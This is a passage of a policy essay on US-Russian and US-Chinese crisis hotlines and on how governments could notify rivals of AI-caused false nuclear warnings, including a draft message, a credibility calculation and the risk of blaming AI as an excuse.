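The US-Russian hotline remained in force as of January 2020, according to Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War*. A second link connects nuclear risk reduction centres, which the two countries agreed in 1987 to set up. The American centre is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the defence ministry. They exchange treaty notifications at all hours, and staff test the line every two hours, according to *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023). The line stayed open after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

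Neither government is known to have closed either link, so both probably still work in 2026, but the public confirmation is years old. The centres may also have less to do because the New START arms treaty, under which they had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications, expired in February 2026.

The risk reduction centres have already carried the kind of message that an AI fault would require. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States raised the alert level of its forces while a military link between the Pentagon and Russia was down. Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage used the centre to tell Moscow about the change. "This is not directed at Russia," he wrote, giving only "current emergency situations" as the reason.

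A message can also reach a government without reaching the people who need it. Norway told Russia's foreign ministry in advance about the research rocket of January 1995, but the notice apparently never reached the radar crew. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think the crew would have received it if Norway and Russia had used the Russian centre. That is plausible, though a defence ministry can also fail to pass on a message. The episode may also have been less dangerous than its reputation suggests. Podvig doubts that President Yeltsin activated his nuclear briefcase that day, because no disinterested source confirms that he did and some evidence suggests that officials demonstrated the briefcase to him a day later.

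### Washington and Beijing

China and the United States are only starting to build a channel for AI incidents. They announced it, along with regular talks on AI, in September 2026 after President Xi's visit to Washington. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that they agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, write that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, so the channel is best regarded as a commitment that the two governments have yet to carry out.

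Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that the United States and China should each be able to warn the other promptly of serious incidents involving their models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert. It is also unclear which incidents the channel would cover. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes a Chinese announcement that refers to "AI incidents" and an American one that refers to "SI incidents", for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. Few engineers would call a program that filters radar tracks superintelligent, so the two governments should state whether such programs count.

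A channel for reporting escaped chatbots and hacking agents may be the wrong place to report a false missile warning. If civilian officials run it, they would have to find the right military officer within minutes, which is roughly where Norway's notice failed. A link between military watch centres would be better for the first message, and the AI channel could handle the explanation later. The American and Chinese defence ministries have had a telephone link since 2008, but Beijing declined a call from the American defence secretary in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

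### Drafting the first message

No government is known to have agreed to report AI faults in its nuclear command system. A modest agreement could require a message whenever a false warning leads to a step that the other side might see, while a fault that a crew caught before taking such a step would stay private. Under such an agreement, the United States would have sent at least three messages in the seven months from November 1979, few enough for each to get attention.

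The message might read:

> Our warning system gave a false alarm at 2:25 a.m. Washington time. We do not believe that we are under attack. You may see bombers with their engines running and a command aircraft in the air. These are precautions and are not directed at you. The bombers will shut down their engines by 3:00. We will write again by 2:50. Please confirm receipt.

The message omits the cause, the name of the faulty component and the state of the backup. It does not mention AI, because the crew may not know the cause yet. NORAD still could not explain its November 1979 failure after four months, so a government that waited to learn the cause might never send a message.

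The two governments could agree on the wording of a malfunction message in advance, in both languages, and leave blanks for times and types of aircraft. This would also avoid using AI to translate a message about an AI failure. *Strengthening Nuclear Crisis Communications* (Steins, 2025) reports that the American risk reduction centre was working on AI translation tools.

While the crew is still checking the alarm, nobody can honestly call it false. A message like ATOM 222 is more suitable then, because it asks the other government whether it has launched anything. In a real attack, sending it would reveal that the defenders had seen the missiles but were not yet sure. That risk is probably acceptable, since a truthful "no" could help end a false alarm and no sensible president would rely on the answer alone.

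In 1977 every outgoing hotline message needed approval from the president, directly or through a senior official. Once the warning centre has found no attack, a duty officer should be able to send the prepared false-alarm message without that approval. The AI should have no access to the hotline.

### Would a rival believe it?

Odom's memo shows how easily an official can dismiss a rival's message as propaganda. Brezhnev's message was a complaint, but officials would view a fault report with the same suspicion, because a government preparing a surprise attack would also want its victim to think that the aircraft had been sent by mistake.

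A calculation with invented numbers shows why the shutdown time is the most useful line in the draft. Suppose a rival sees the bombers start their engines and puts the odds of attack preparations rather than a malfunction at 1 to 10, or about 9 per cent. Suppose also that a government with a malfunction always sends the message, and one preparing an attack sends it half the time as a trick. The message then lowers the odds to 1 to 20, or about 5 per cent. If the engines shut down on time in 95 per cent of malfunctions but only 5 per cent of attack preparations, seeing them stop lowers the odds by a further factor of 19, to 1 to 380, or about 0.3 per cent.

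The assurance alone contributed a factor of two, and the promise that the rival could check contributed a factor of nineteen. The sender must therefore name a deadline it is sure to meet, because a broken promise would make the aircraft look more threatening than silence would have. Pacific Command's aircraft would have been a poor choice for such a promise in June 1980, because it stayed in the air for hours.

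### Does telling a rival expose a weakness?

Governments have good reason to withhold technical details of a fault, because an enemy who learns of it may attack while the system is impaired. That risk is a weaker reason for silence about aircraft the enemy can already see. News of a malfunction may also get out quickly. Newspapers reported the November 1979 alert within two days.

Tampering is a harder case because a hacker who caused the false warning could learn from the message that the attack worked and how the crews responded. The hacker may learn much the same from visible aircraft, which is another reason to limit the duty to notify to cases with visible activity. A country with few weapons that would survive a first strike may still refuse, because it has more to fear from admitting any fault.

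### "The AI did it"

Governments might also use AI as an excuse. A state could send aircraft towards a border to test its neighbour's reaction, then blame a planning program, and outsiders would struggle to disprove that claim. Brezhnev's 1979 answer still applies, because people chose to install the program and decided what it could do. Under the 1971 agreement, each side also promised to maintain its own safeguards against accidental and unauthorised use.

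An agreement on AI faults should specify that reporting a fault does not excuse the damage it causes. Leaving the cause out of the first message helps keep it from being used as an excuse. A later report could describe the cause, name the official responsible and list what has changed. A government that repeatedly blamed AI without changing anything would soon lose credibility.

### Practice, lessons and a spare network

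The other proposals would take longer, though exchanging lessons from past malfunctions is probably the easiest of them. Soviet and American warning systems both mistook training or test data for an attack within a two-year period. Engineers on either side could have described the problem without revealing a radar's range, but neither government wanted to admit that it had happened. Governments could more easily share reports that cover only repaired faults and omit system names.

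Joint exercises could begin with each side sending a practice version of the message while the other times how long it takes to reach the officer who watches the radar. The practice version needs its own code number and must not contain the live text, since Hawaii's false alert in 2018 began with a drill recording that contained live text. Officials from both countries would learn more from larger exercises that simulate an AI failure, but these might reveal how each side makes decisions.

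CATALINK, a project the Institute for Security and Technology began in 2019, is meant to keep messages moving if existing links fail. It would supplement the present hotlines with a worldwide mesh network that more than two countries could use. The network's many linked devices would pass messages along and route them around any devices that break. In May 2025 it was still a concept. Participants in a workshop that Steins summarises wanted Russian and Chinese engineers to comment on the design, and thought satellites might help where ground equipment was damaged.

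The Pentagon's loss of its link in 2001 is a good argument for a spare network such as CATALINK. But CATALINK would not have improved the exchange of 1979, when the lines were working and nobody in Washington is known to have used them to tell Moscow about the false alarm. The United States and Russia could agree on a message and authorize an officer to send it over their existing lines, which would cost far less than a new network.
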